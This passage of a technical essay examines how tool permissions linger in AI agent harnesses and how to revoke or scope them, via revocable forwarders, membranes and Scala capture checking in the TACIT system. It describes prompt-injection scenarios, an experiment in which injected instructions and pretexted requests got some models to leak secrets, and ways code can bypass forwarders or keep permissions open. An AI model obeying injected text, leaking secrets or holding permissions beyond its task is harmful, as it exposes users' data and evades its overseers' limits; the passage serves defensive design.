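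Leaked permissions make confused deputies more dangerous, though. If `read_invoice` is still available while the agent books a holiday, a fake hotel can send the agent a message asking for invoices. Without the leftover handler, the fake hotel would have no invoice permission to exploit.

### Objections to the comparison

A closure lets the model use a token without seeing it, which is a good reason to prefer closures to putting the token in the model's instructions. Anthropic takes this further for some of its hosted agents' tools. It keeps the tokens in a vault, and a separate proxy fetches them and calls the outside service, so even the harness never receives a credential.

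But hiding a token doesn't end its use. The login-key programs exist mainly to hide the key, yet anyone who can communicate with one can usually have it sign requests. The protocol therefore lets a user set a number of seconds after which the program deletes the key, or require confirmation for every use. Damien Miller's specification also permits software to keep accepting requests from a remote computer after the session that asked for this access has closed. An intruder on that computer might be able to use the key without ever seeing it. Similarly, a vault prevents a lingering permission only if something makes it, or the proxy in front of it, stop serving the finished task.

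Another objection is that many tool handlers are not closures. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that one of MCP's two ways of communicating runs the tool server as a separate process on the user's computer. The MCP specification advises such servers to take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that the operating system gives a process when it starts. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that the revision current in September 2026 kept this advice. A server that does this may have no nested function and no cell that holds the token.

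The four conditions still apply, because none of them is specific to closures. The process can read its token for as long as it runs, the harness can send it requests, and the service can keep accepting the token after the user has lost interest. The help that a programming language can give does not carry over, because a compiler that tracks which variables a function captures cannot track a setting in another process. But stopping a process is often easier than finding every reference to a function.

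The comparison is weaker for stored approvals. Among the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues examined, Codex stores the beginning of a command the user has allowed, and Goose stores the name of a tool. These rules contain no credentials. They let the agent act without asking the user, but its power to act comes from the user's account. Retaining a permission then has to mean that the rule still matches the action, which stretches the original idea.

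The most awkward objection a critic might raise is that the comparison with closures explains only the easy conditions and leaves out lapse, the one that makes the handler a leak. Deciding whether a task has ended means judging what a person wants, which compilers don't do. The other conditions describe a program and a service, so an engineer can test them.

MDN explains that no general procedure can determine whether a program will need a piece of memory again, so garbage collectors keep whatever the program can still reach. A harness that can't determine whether an agent still needs a permission can also use a substitute, such as a passed test, a closed conversation or a time limit.

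The two substitutes fail in different ways, however. A garbage collector errs by keeping memory too long, which wastes space but never breaks a working program. A harness cannot simply err on the same side, because it is meant to prevent permissions from lasting too long. Ending permissions early also causes problems. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking people to approve things again too often tires them and leads them to grant broad permissions that the system remembers. A harness that closes the invoice task after every answer could push its user into approving all invoices permanently.

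## Permissions as object references, and how to revoke them

Once a harness determines that a task is over, it still needs a way to stop the handler from working. The object-capability model offers one by treating a reference to an object as the permission to use it, so a program can affect only the objects it holds references to.

Dennis and Van Horn introduced the word "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which describes the core of a hypothetical operating system for computers that run several people's programs at once. The system uses capabilities both to share objects and to protect programs from one another. *Protection in Programming Languages* (Morris, 1973) applies protection within a single program, where one part may need protection from another part's malfunction. One of its mechanisms is a function that produces other functions, as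 `start_task` does. The blog post *Protection in programming languages* (2016) opens with Morris's remark that programs need not be hostile to interfere with each other catastrophically. A leftover handler can also do harm without hostile intent, because an agent may call it by mistake.

### A closure as a bundle of permissions

*A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus* (Rees, 1996) describes a working system that Rees built on this idea. A security kernel is the innermost part of a system, which protects the rest. Rees's kernel was the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for defining and applying functions, plus a few additions such as changeable memory cells and access to hardware. It supported a full version of Scheme, which ran mobile robots at Cornell without any other operating system.

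In this kernel, a procedure can use only the values of its free variables and the arguments of the current call. Its caller can reach those free variables only through the procedure's own code. If Python enforced the same rule, code that held `read_invoice` could read invoices but could not extract the token and use it to pay one.

Rees controlled what each user could do by choosing the names in that user's starting environment. An administrator gave every user the harmless utilities, plus the user's own keyboard and screen. The system needed no rule against reading someone else's keyboard, because nothing in a user's environment gave access to it.

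Mark Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) treats both a closure and a running process in a capability-based operating system as code together with a set of references. It lists every way such an object can acquire a reference.

| Way | What happens | In the invoice program |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The object already has the reference when the program starts | The module has `billing` |
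| Parenthood | Code that creates an object gets the first reference to it | `start_task` creates `read_invoice` and is briefly its only holder |
| Endowment | The creator gives a new object references that the creator already holds | `read_invoice` starts out with `token` |
| Introduction | Code that can reach two objects passes one to the other in a call | `start_task` hands `read_invoice` to the registry |

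A returned value also counts as an introduction, since the callee passes it back to the caller. Assigning to a variable can drop or rearrange references but never creates a new one. Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that if no chain of references joins two parts of a program, nothing either part does can join them. An engineer can therefore follow the references to find the limit of what a piece of code could ever affect, without predicting what the code will do, which is useful when a language model writes it.

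The entry for endowment needs a qualification because the token is data, not a capability. In Miller's model, anyone who can work out a number or string can have it, whether it is 7 or a private key.

### What a language has to forbid

Ordinary object-oriented languages already follow most of these rules. To make the rules reliable enough for security, a language must also forbid some operations that most programs never need.

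One way for code to get a reference it was never given is to invent one. C++ lets a program convert an integer into a pointer, so code could guess a handler's address. Memory-safe languages do not allow this. Another way is to look inside an object or closure from outside, as Python allows through `__closure__`.

Some global variables are dangerous because they are powerful in themselves. Every function in the invoice program's module can call `billing.sign_in()`, and if signing in requires nobody's consent, any of them can get a new token after the harness has disabled the old handler. Other global variables are dangerous because they can change. Any function in the module can get `read_invoice` from `registry`, even though no code ever passed it the handler. Miller excludes Java and Smalltalk from the object-capability model because their changeable global state lets objects interact without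 holding references to each other. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, solves this by requiring that global variables never change and contain only unchangeable data.

A version of the invoice program that followed the discipline would pass `registry` as an argument to the functions that need it, and `sign_in` only to the code that starts tasks. In larger programs this requires extra arguments, because a function deep in the program can use a permission only if every function above it passes it down.

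Odersky, Zhao and colleagues call this awkward in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). Their system for AI agents avoids the problem by having the compiler track capabilities, which makes global ones safe to allow. Otherwise it uses object capabilities in their original form. Instead of calling tools directly, the agent writes short programs in a restricted version of the language Scala, and these programs can reach files, other processes or the network only through a small library. In one example, an agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarize the changes. Its environment contains a document database, one output file, and tools for comparing and summarizing text. Text hidden in a contract might still persuade the model to try to send the contract to a stranger, but the program it writes would have no capability for doing so.

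### The objection that nobody can take a reference back

These rules all govern how code gets a reference, but none limits how long code keeps it. Rees gives an example in which one user publishes a sorting procedure and another wants to use it on a list of credit card numbers. The procedure could sort correctly and save the list in a memory cell that only its author can read. Rees proposes that a trusted third party compile the source code and reject any procedure that assigns to a cell. This test is safe but crude, since it also rejects a procedure that only counts how often it has run.

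Critics of capabilities turned this into a general objection. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which says that unforgeable references make delegation trivial and "revocation is infeasible". The objection starts from two correct premises: once code holds a reference, no other code can remove it, and the reference alone is enough to use the object.

Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974) examined the problem of revoking capabilities in detail. Suppose one program gives another a capability for a file and later trusts it less. Sending a weaker capability as a replacement achieves nothing, because the recipient can keep both. Redell considered several other remedies, most of which have a counterpart in an agent's harness.

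The first program could search the second one's memory and delete the capability. But the second program may move its copies during the search, and some may already have gone to third parties. A harness that used Python's `gc` module to look for leftover handlers would have the same difficulty. The system could mark a capability as impossible to copy, but then the recipient could not even pass it to a helper function. Or the owner could give the file a new identity, but this would invalidate every existing capability for it, including those of programs that still need it. Cancelling a token shared by the invoice task and the tax return has the same effect.

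Redell's next idea was indirection, where the owner keeps the capability in a numbered slot and tells the recipient only to use whatever is in that slot. The owner can then end the access by emptying the slot. The danger is that if the owner later puts something else there, the earlier recipient can use that too.

The invoice program's registry is a set of such slots, with names instead of numbers. Suppose the first task leaves behind a failed call to `"read_invoice"` in a retry queue. The harness deletes the handler, and the next task registers a new one under the same name with another customer's token. The retried call then reaches the second customer's invoices. To avoid this, the harness must create a new intermediary for each grant and never reuse one.

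The intermediary answers the objection. Miller and colleagues describe it as a pair of connected objects. The recipient gets the first, which forwards every message to the protected object. The owner keeps the second, which can stop the forwarding. They concede that this doesn't strictly revoke a capability, since the recipient still holds a reference to the first object. But once forwarding stops, messages sent to that object no longer reach the protected one.

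They credit the method to Redell. In his thesis, he already calls such an intermediary, or "caretaker", a standard escape hatch in protection systems, and treats it as only a starting point. His own design built the indirection into the operating system.

### The revocable forwarder

In Python the pair takes nine lines.

```python
def make_revocable(target):
    def forwarder(*args, **kwargs):
        if target is None:
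            raise PermissionError("revoked")
        return target(*args, **kwargs)
    def revoke():
        nonlocal target
        target = None
    return forwarder, revoke
```

Both inner functions close over the same variable, `target`. If `forwarder` had its own copy, `revoke` could not affect it. The invoice program needs few changes.

```python
def start_task(token):
    def read_invoice(id):
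        return billing.get_invoice(id, token)
    forwarder, revoke = make_revocable(read_invoice)
    registry["read_invoice"] = forwarder
    return revoke

end_task = start_task(billing.sign_in())
run_tool("read_invoice", {"id": 1041})   # returns the invoice
end_task()
run_tool("read_invoice", {"id": 2210})   # PermissionError: revoked
```

The two tool calls begin identically and part ways at the variable `target`.

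| Step | Invoice 1041, before revocation | Invoice 2210, after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| `run_tool` looks up the name | It finds `forwarder` | It finds the same `forwarder` |
| `forwarder` checks `target` | `target` is `read_invoice` | `target` is `None` |
| `read_invoice` runs | It reads the token from its cell | It does not run |
| The invoicing service | It receives a request with the token | It receives nothing |
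| `run_tool` returns | The invoice | Nothing, because of the error |

After `end_task()`, nothing refers to `read_invoice`, so CPython frees it. CPython also frees the token unless `billing` has a copy. The harness can still call the forwarder, but the permission has not outlasted the task.

Miller's version of the caretaker keeps the reference to the protected object and checks a separate variable, `enabled`, which the owner can set to false and later back to true. Redell also thought that restoring a permission could be useful, because the owner would not have to hand out new capabilities each time they decided to trust the holder again. This is convenient for a harness that pauses a task overnight. But the token stays in memory throughout, and any code that gains write access to `enabled` can turn the permission back on.

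Calling `revoke` does more than deleting the registry entry does. If a retry queue, a log object and a second agent all hold copies of the forwarder, one call disables every copy, including any the harness doesn't know about. Miller and colleagues make the same point about a recipient who passes the forwarder on to someone else. The harness can also make two forwarders for one handler, one for the invoice task and one for the tax return, so that revoking the first leaves the second working.

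Forwarders complicate audits. Miller discusses a proposal to give a security officer a list of every program permitted to use an object. The list would omit any program that reaches the object through a forwarder, so careful programmers who use forwarders would make it less informative. In the invoice program, a search for references to `read_invoice` would find the cell inside the forwarder but not the harness, the queue or the second agent. After revocation, the registry would still list a tool called `read_invoice`, although it no longer works.

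### What the extra step costs

In a reply to *Capability Myths Demolished* on a cryptography mailing list, Peter Gutmann (2015) complained that one can "demolish" any myth by carefully choosing examples and offering theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. His warning is fair, and Redell himself had named two practical drawbacks of caretakers.

The first was speed, because calling a caretaker in the systems he studied could take much longer than the memory access it guarded. Later capability systems reduced the delay by caching the result of the indirection. The delay hardly matters for a tool handler, since one more function call takes far less time than a request to an invoicing service.

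Redell's second complaint is still relevant. A caretaker is a different kind of object from the one it protects, and code that expects the original may not accept it. Many agent frameworks read a Python function's name, description and parameters to write the tool's schema, and `forwarder` shows them only `*args` and `**kwargs`. Python's usual remedy is `functools.wraps`, which copies the original function's details to the wrapper. It also gives the wrapper an attribute, `__wrapped__`, that refers to the original function. After revocation, this line would still return an invoice:

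```python
registry["read_invoice"].__wrapped__(2210)
```

While trying to make the forwarder look right, the programmer added a second path to the handler, and `revoke` does not close that path. The programmer can avoid this by copying the name and description by hand and writing the schema separately.

### References that get past the forwarder

The `__wrapped__` attribute is one instance of a broader weakness. A forwarder stands between two objects only as long as neither gets a direct reference to the other, or to something equally powerful. Suppose the handler returns a function for fetching pages of results:

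```python
def list_invoices(year):
    def page(number):
        return billing.get_page(year, number, token)
    return page
```

The harness wraps `list_invoices` in a forwarder, and the agent's code calls the forwarder once and keeps the `page` function it returns. After revocation, further calls to the forwarder fail, but `page(2)` still fetches invoices because `page` has its own reference to the token's cell and bypasses the forwarder. The same problem occurs on the first call to an object whose methods return the object itself, a common style that lets programmers chain calls.

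An agent that exchanges only text with its tools is largely safe from this, because the harness converts each result to text before the model sees it, and functions are lost in the conversion. An agent that writes and runs programs is more exposed. In Odersky and colleagues' system, for example, a session can keep definitions from one piece of the agent's code to the next. A programmer who relied only on forwarders in such a session would have to check everything the tools returned.

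### Membranes

A membrane does that checking automatically. It starts as a forwarder around one object, and whenever a reference crosses it in either direction, it wraps that reference in another forwarder. One switch controls them all. This version, adapted from Miller's, handles functions only:

```python
def make_membrane(target):
    live = True
    def wrap(value):
        if not callable(value):
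            return value                 # plain data passes unchanged
        def forwarder(*args):
            if not live:
                raise PermissionError("revoked")
            return wrap(value(*[wrap(a) for a in args]))
        return forwarder
    def revoke():
        nonlocal live
        live = False
    return wrap(target), revoke
```

If the harness puts `list_invoices` behind this membrane, the agent's code receives a wrapped `page`. `page(2)` works until the harness calls `revoke`, and then raises an error.

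The membrane wraps arguments as well as results because a reference can also escape through a callback. Suppose the agent's code passes in a function, `notify`, and the protected code calls `notify(page)`. If the membrane wrapped only results, `notify` would receive the real `page`. Because it also wraps arguments, the protected code gets a wrapped `notify`, which wraps `page` before passing it to the agent's code. Miller points out that a plain caretaker protects its owner only if the protected object does not expose itself, whereas a membrane keeps the two sides apart even if code on both sides tries to stay connected.

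A practical membrane must also wrap objects with methods and functions inside lists and dictionaries, all of which the version above lets through unwrapped. It should also recognize a reference that leaves through the membrane and comes back, or the reference will get another wrapper each time.

Membranes can also cut off too much. If a tool returns a finished report as an object, revocation disables the report along with everything else, even though the user may want to keep it. The harness has to copy the results out as plain data before revocation.

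JavaScript has had a built-in revocable forwarder since 2015. `Proxy.revocable` takes an object or function and returns a stand-in for it and a function that disables the stand-in.

```javascript
const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(readInvoice, {});
registry.set("read_invoice", proxy);
registry.get("read_invoice")(1041);      // returns the invoice
revoke();
registry.get("read_invoice")(2210);      // TypeError
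```

The stand-in forwards property lookups and assignments as well as calls, so it can replace a whole object. Revocation is permanent. The second argument can contain functions that take over particular operations, and programmers build membranes by using these functions to wrap every argument, result and property. Here the argument is empty, so `Proxy.revocable` makes a plain forwarder, and code using the stand-in receives a function like `page` unwrapped. Redell's complaint about interfaces also applies to stand-ins. A stand-in for a `Map`, JavaScript's built-in table type, raises an error when code calls its `get` method, because the method needs internal data that only the real `Map` has.

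### Raw tokens pass through

If a handler returns the token itself, perhaps inside an error message, neither a forwarder nor a membrane can take it back. Miller's membrane lets data through unwrapped because, according to a comment in his code, data provides "only irrevocable knowledge", so wrapping it would be pointless. A forwarder or membrane also can't take back a download link that works for anyone who has it, which an invoicing service might well send with each invoice.

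Critics who said that capabilities can't be revoked were partly right. Miller and colleagues distinguish capabilities that work as object references from capabilities that work like keys, which holders can copy and give to anyone. They accept that access is irrevocable in a system of keys, because a key opens its lock directly and leaves no place for a forwarder. An access token looks very much like this kind of key.

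E, the capability language in Miller's thesis, also has to use strings, because a memory reference doesn't work on another computer. When a program in E shares an object across a network, the program's machine generates an unguessable number for the object, and anyone who learns the number and where to send it can use the object. Access can still be revoked, because the number can stand for a forwarder instead of the object itself, and the forwarder stays on the machine that issued the number.

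An invoicing service that can cancel its tokens looks up each token in its own records before acting, and this lookup serves the same purpose as a forwarder. A forwarder in the harness can stop only the calls that pass through the harness.

### Deciding when to use the switch

Redell's most general objection to caretakers was that they provide a framework for a solution without specifying the basis for refusing a request. The same is true of all the code above. If no code calls `end_task`, the revised invoice program behaves exactly like the original, and the second invoice still arrives.

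Even a harness that means to revoke can lose the means to do it. Suppose it starts another task with the same line, `end_task = start_task(billing.sign_in())`, before ending the first. The variable now holds the second task's switch, and nothing refers to the first task's. If a retry queue still has the first forwarder, no code can disable it any more. A harness should therefore store each switch under the task it belongs to, and keep it until it has used it. (Calls already under way when it does so are a separate difficulty, because `forwarder` checks `target` only at the start.)

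Redell did propose one rule for automatic revocation. A program that calls another can mark any capability it passes as temporary. The system wraps the marked capabilities, stores the means of revoking them next to the record of where to return, and revokes them when the call ends. He also suggested a channel whose messages carry capabilities that last only until the next message, and a rental service that guarantees the owner that access will end on a set date and the renter that it will not end sooner.

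Python can imitate the first rule if one call covers the whole task. Here `agent_loop` stands for the harness's loop, and `read_invoice` is a handler that already has its token.

```python
def run_task(request, read_invoice):
    handler, revoke = make_revocable(read_invoice)
    try:
        return agent_loop(request, {"read_invoice": handler})
    finally:
        revoke()
```

The `finally` block runs whether the loop finishes normally or fails, so the programmer can't forget to revoke access on a rarely used path. Any copy of `handler` the agent's code has saved stops working at the same moment. But the loop may return when the task has only paused, and a follow-up question would need a new forwarder and possibly a new sign-in. If `agent_loop` instead waits for the user's next message before returning, the handler keeps working for as long as the user is silent.

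## Type systems that stop a permission from leaving its block

A forwarder lets a permission escape the block of code that received it and disables the permission afterwards. A compiler can make this revocation unnecessary by rejecting any program in which a permission could escape.

### Earlier ways of confining a function

Pascal's ban on returning nested functions was a simple version of this idea, and it ruled out the upward funarg entirely. Osvald, Essertel and colleagues presented a more selective version, second-class values, at the SPLASH programming conference in 2016. As *Tracking Captured Variables in Types* (2021) explains, a program can pass a second-class value to a function but never return it from one, and only other second-class values can close over it. Ordinary, first-class values have no such limits. The rule is stricter than safety requires. It forbids a function from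 returning a logger even to the caller that supplied it, although nothing would escape.

Region types restrict pointers instead. A region is an area of memory that the program frees all at once. Each pointer's type names its region, so the compiler can reject code that uses a pointer after its region is freed. Cyclone, a safe dialect of C from the early 2000s, had region types and influenced Rust. In Rust, a reference's type includes a lifetime, the stretch of the program during which the reference is valid. *Scoped Capabilities*, a page of Scala's documentation, gives a Rust example in which a function opens a file and lends it to a block of code. If the block assigns the borrowed reference to a variable outside the block, the Rust compiler reports an error.

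Rust's lifetimes protect memory, though, and a permission can outlast the memory that first held it. If a block copies an access token into a new string, the copy has its own memory, so Rust lets it leave the block.

### Capture sets

Most type systems cannot express that a function holds a permission. `read_invoice` takes an invoice number and returns an invoice, and its type is the same whether or not it has captured a token. In *Capturing Types* (2023), Lhoták, Brachthäuser and colleagues argue that a language could guarantee many safety properties if types also recorded which free variables a value had captured.

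Scala 3 has an experimental capture checker that stops a capability from leaving its block. A programmer can declare that objects of a certain class, such as files or network connections, are capabilities. The type of any other value can then carry a capture set, which lists the capabilities the value may retain. `Logger^{out}` is the type of a logger that may retain the file `out`. A plain `Logger` retains no capabilities, and a `Logger^` may retain any.

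For functions, the capture set goes on the arrow. Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* distinguishes these forms:

| Type | What the function may capture |
|---|---|
| `A -> B` | No capabilities. Such a function is called pure. |
| `A ->{c, d} B` | Only `c` and `d` |
| `A => B` | Any capabilities |

The compiler works out a function's capture set from its body. For example, `(s: String) => f.write(s)` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that the function returns no useful value. If the invoicing token were a tracked capability, the type of `read_invoice` would list it. The type of `show`, the formatting function that used only a currency, would not list it, even in an implementation whose closures kept the token in memory.

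A function that captures less can stand in for one that is allowed to capture more. In symbols, for types T₁ and T₂ with capture sets C₁ and C₂:

T₁^C₁ <: T₂^C₂ if T₁ <: T₂ and C₁ <: C₂

Between types, S <: T means that a value of type S is acceptable wherever the program expects type T. Between capture sets, C₁ <: C₂ means that C₂ accounts for everything in C₁. Apart from a special rule for class fields, this holds if every capability in C₁ is either in C₂ or has a type whose own capture set C₂ accounts for. For example, if the logger `lg` retains the file `out`, then {lg} <: {out}. The reverse does not hold, because code with `lg` can only write log messages, whereas code with `out` can write anything to the file.

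A capture set is an upper bound, so it includes a file even if the function uses it only in a branch that never runs. As a result, the checker sometimes rejects a harmless program. The check is fairly fast. *What's in the Box* (2025) found that it took less than 15% of the total time to compile Scala's standard library.

### Why a block cannot return its own capability

Odersky and colleagues use capture sets to limit how long an agent's code can keep access to files. Their central function has this form, slightly simplified:

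```scala
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)
    (block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

It creates a `FileSystem` capability for the directory `root`, passes it to a block of code, invalidates it when the block returns, and gives the block's result to the caller. `T` is a placeholder for the type of that result, which differs from call to call. Their example of a program that tries to smuggle the capability out looks like this:

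```scala
val bad = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("secret.txt").read()
bad()
```

The block doesn't read the file. It returns a function that would read it later, when `bad()` runs and the block is over. The compiler rejects the program by the following steps:

1. The `^` after `FileSystem` makes `fs` a tracked capability.
2. The inner function uses `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`.
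3. The inner function is the block's result, so `T` would have to be `() ->{fs} String`.
4. `T` is also the type of `bad`, which is outside the block, where there is no variable `fs`. A capture set can contain only capabilities that are visible where the set is defined.
5. No permitted `T` fits, so the compiler reports an error and the program never runs.

The compiler can sometimes replace a name that is not visible outside its scope with one that is. If a function receives `fs`, builds a local logger from it and returns the logger, the compiler cannot name the local variable in the result's type, but it can name `fs`, which the logger retains and the caller can see. With `requestFileSystem`, the caller can see nothing that accounts for the new capability. The general set `any`, which `^` stands for, does not account for it either. According to Scala's documentation, each scope has its own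 `any`, and the one outside a block cannot include a capability that belongs inside it.

Lexical scope alone does not limit how long a captured variable lasts. Capture checking puts the variable's name into the closure's type, so the closure can't be used where that name has no meaning. For tracked capabilities, scope therefore limits lifetime too. *Scoped Capabilities for Polymorphic Effects* (2022), which describes an earlier form of the checker, gives an error message for programs that break this rule, with the explanation that a capability probably "persists longer than its allowed lifetime".

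The same rule covers less obvious escapes:

| What the block does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the text of a file | Accepted | A string retains no capability |
| Returns a list of file entries | Rejected | Each entry retains `fs` |
| Assigns a function that uses `fs` to an outside variable | Rejected | The variable's type cannot mention `fs` |
| Writes to a file while building an ordinary list, and returns the list | Accepted | The writing is over before the block returns |
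| Does the same with a lazy list, which computes each element on demand | Rejected | Some of the writing would happen later |

The file entries resemble the `page` function that got past the forwarder, but here their types give them away.

Hiding a capability's name is not enough to keep it inside its block. Scala can pass a file handle to a block implicitly, so that the programmer never mentions it, but *Typestate via Revocable Capabilities* (2025) points out that programmers can bypass this and the handle can still escape. Sometimes a programmer wants a capability to leave, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) provides a label, `Unscoped`, for capabilities that a block may return.

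### The invoice program in Scala

Because a raw access token is plain data, a closure that captured nothing else would have a pure type and could go anywhere. To get any protection, the programmer has to wrap the token in a class and declare the class a capability:

```scala
class Invoices(token: String) extends caps.SharedCapability:
  def read(id: Int): String = Billing.getInvoice(id, token)

def withInvoices[T](block: Invoices^ => T): T =
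  block(Invoices(Billing.signIn()))
```

Assume that only this trusted code can use `Billing`, and that a table called `registry` already exists outside the block. This program then fails to compile:

```scala
withInvoices: invoices =>
  registry("read_invoice") = id => invoices.read(id)
```

This line caused the leak in the Python version, but an ordinary harness also works this way, registering a handler first and calling it later. The compiler cannot allow the handler during the invoice task and forbid it afterwards, because it doesn't track tasks. To get the protection, a harness must make every tool call inside the block, either by running its whole loop there or by having the agent write a program that makes all its calls before the block ends.

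### TACIT

Odersky and colleagues have the agent write programs. Their harness, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), is an MCP server, so agents such as Claude Code can connect to it without modification. The model sends Scala code as the argument of a tool call. If the code passes the compiler's checks, TACIT runs it and returns the output. Otherwise the model receives the error message and can try again.

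In TACIT's library, `requestFileSystem` opens a block for one directory, `requestExecPermission` for a list of commands, and `requestNetwork` for a list of hosts. lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's GitHub page, recommends disabling the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools. An agent that still had them could bypass the compiler.

TACIT also has to stop code from hiding a capability from the type system. In ordinary Scala, an unchecked cast could relabel a `() ->{fs} String` as a `() -> String`, and the function could then leave the block. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a subset of the language that excludes such casts, run-time reflection (which lets code inspect and manipulate objects indirectly), and global objects that aren't safe. The compiler's safe mode was still under development in March 2026, so TACIT enforced these rules by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns.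 A newer version can also use the compiler's safe mode, according to Glama's *TACIT*, a directory entry that reproduces the project's later documentation.

Suppose that in one turn the agent opens a block, reads a contract and returns a summary, which the session stores as `summary`. In the next turn the user asks how long the summary is, and the agent's new code can use `summary` to answer. The new code can't use the earlier `FileSystem` capability, because the block has returned and no stored definition can have retained that capability.

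TACIT also protects secret files by wrapping their text in `Classified[String]`, which shows only asterisks when printed. Code can transform the hidden text by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, and the result stays wrapped. `map` accepts only pure functions, so the function can't print the text, save it or send it anywhere. For work that needs a language model, such as summarizing, TACIT sends the wrapped text to a second, trusted model and wraps the answer too.

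### What the experiments tested

To test this protection, Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary user tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. Some injections imitated system messages or supplied ready-made code for reading the secrets. Another 11 tasks were malicious requests from the user. Five asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as an emergency that required new passwords. The researchers ran these 131 trials twice for each model, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once with the secrets as plain strings. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

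| Model | Trials | Secure with wrappers | Secure with plain strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

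Without the wrappers, Sonnet revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. The wrappers did not prevent useful work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with them and 83.3% without, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's gap is partly an artifact, because Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

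These trials test whether information leaks, not how long a permission such as a credential lasts. The researchers never ended a task and then checked whether the agent could still use what it had received, so the 100% is not a success rate for preventing lingering permissions.

The evidence on lifetimes consists of machine-checked proofs and one example. The proofs show that the basic type system behind capture checking is sound, although Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode needs a further argument. The example is an error they reproduce from one of their benchmark runs. An agent searched a directory and tried to return the list of file entries from its `requestFileSystem` block, and the compiler rejected the code. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the agent did make the mistake that the rule is meant to catch.

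Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, with two other models. Only 1 of 1,926 attacks succeeded by the benchmark's criterion, and in that case the agent had booked the correct hotel but quoted a review that recommended another. They compared TACIT with CaMeL, a system that tracks data while a program runs, and described the two as comparably useful, though the results varied widely. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

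A separate set of experiments used two benchmarks to test whether agents perform worse when they write typed Scala. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and the researchers ran each of its tasks ten times. SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software bugs to fix.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary tool calls | Scala programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
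| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, shop | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, shop | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, shop | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

On τ²-bench the Scala version scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher every time, which the researchers credit to clearer return types and the compiler's error messages. Compilation errors were rare there. Depending on the model and the domain, 0.32% to 7.93% of code snippets needed another attempt, and those needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. On SWE-bench Lite the Scala version solved about five fewer faults.

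The τ²-bench results provide little evidence about scoped permissions, however, because the published methods for the airline and the shop, such as `cancelReservation`, take no capability and need no block. An agent using them has to write correct Scala but never has to finish its work before a permission runs out. SWE-bench Lite is the better test, since the agent there needed blocks to reach files and run commands, but those results cover only one model.

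### Limits of the guarantee

Odersky and colleagues list several things that TACIT doesn't prevent. An agent can still give a wrong answer or leak information through timing, for instance by making a computation on secret text take longer if the text contains a certain word.

Commands are a larger gap because the compiler has no control over what another program does once the agent's code starts it. The researchers recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox, which restricts a program through the operating system. The gap also affects lifetimes, because a command can leave a process running in the background after its block has returned.

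The guarantee also depends on the library. A programmer can mark a module with `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the rules of safe mode, and must then verify by other means that it is safe. The project's GitHub page explains how to add a database permission using a library function that creates the permission, runs the block and returns the result, but doesn't disable the permission afterward. If the programmer forgets to declare the new class a capability, the compiler doesn't track it, and agent code can carry a working database permission out of the block. Putting a revocable forwarder inside the library function would limit the damage.

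### Blocks that stay open

Even with a perfect compiler and library, the rule guarantees only that a permission ends with its block. It sets no limit on how long the block runs. An agent could write this program, in which `check` is any function that reads the files and acts on them:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  while true do check()
}
```

The permission never leaves its block, so the program is legal, and it can read `/data` until somebody stops it. TACIT's newer version can limit how long each piece of code runs, but the limit is off by default. Even when it is on, a loop that only computes and never checks for interruption keeps running in the background after the agent receives a timeout error.

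A block can also be too wide. If a harness puts its whole conversation loop inside `withInvoices`, the code still compiles, and the agent can read invoices while it books a holiday. Narrower blocks, perhaps one for each subgoal, require someone to decide where each subgoal ends. In TACIT, the agent writes the blocks, so it makes that decision. It also chooses the directory, though the newer version limits it to a list of permitted directories, or to the directory where the server started if nobody supplies a list.

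After a block ends, the agent can open another. `requestFileSystem` requires a capability for input and output, but TACIT makes that capability available throughout a session. The agent's code in the next turn can't use the old `fs`, but it can call `requestFileSystem("/data")` again and get a new one. If a permission lasts as long as anything can still cause its effect, the agent has kept its permission to read those files, even though no closure has retained it.

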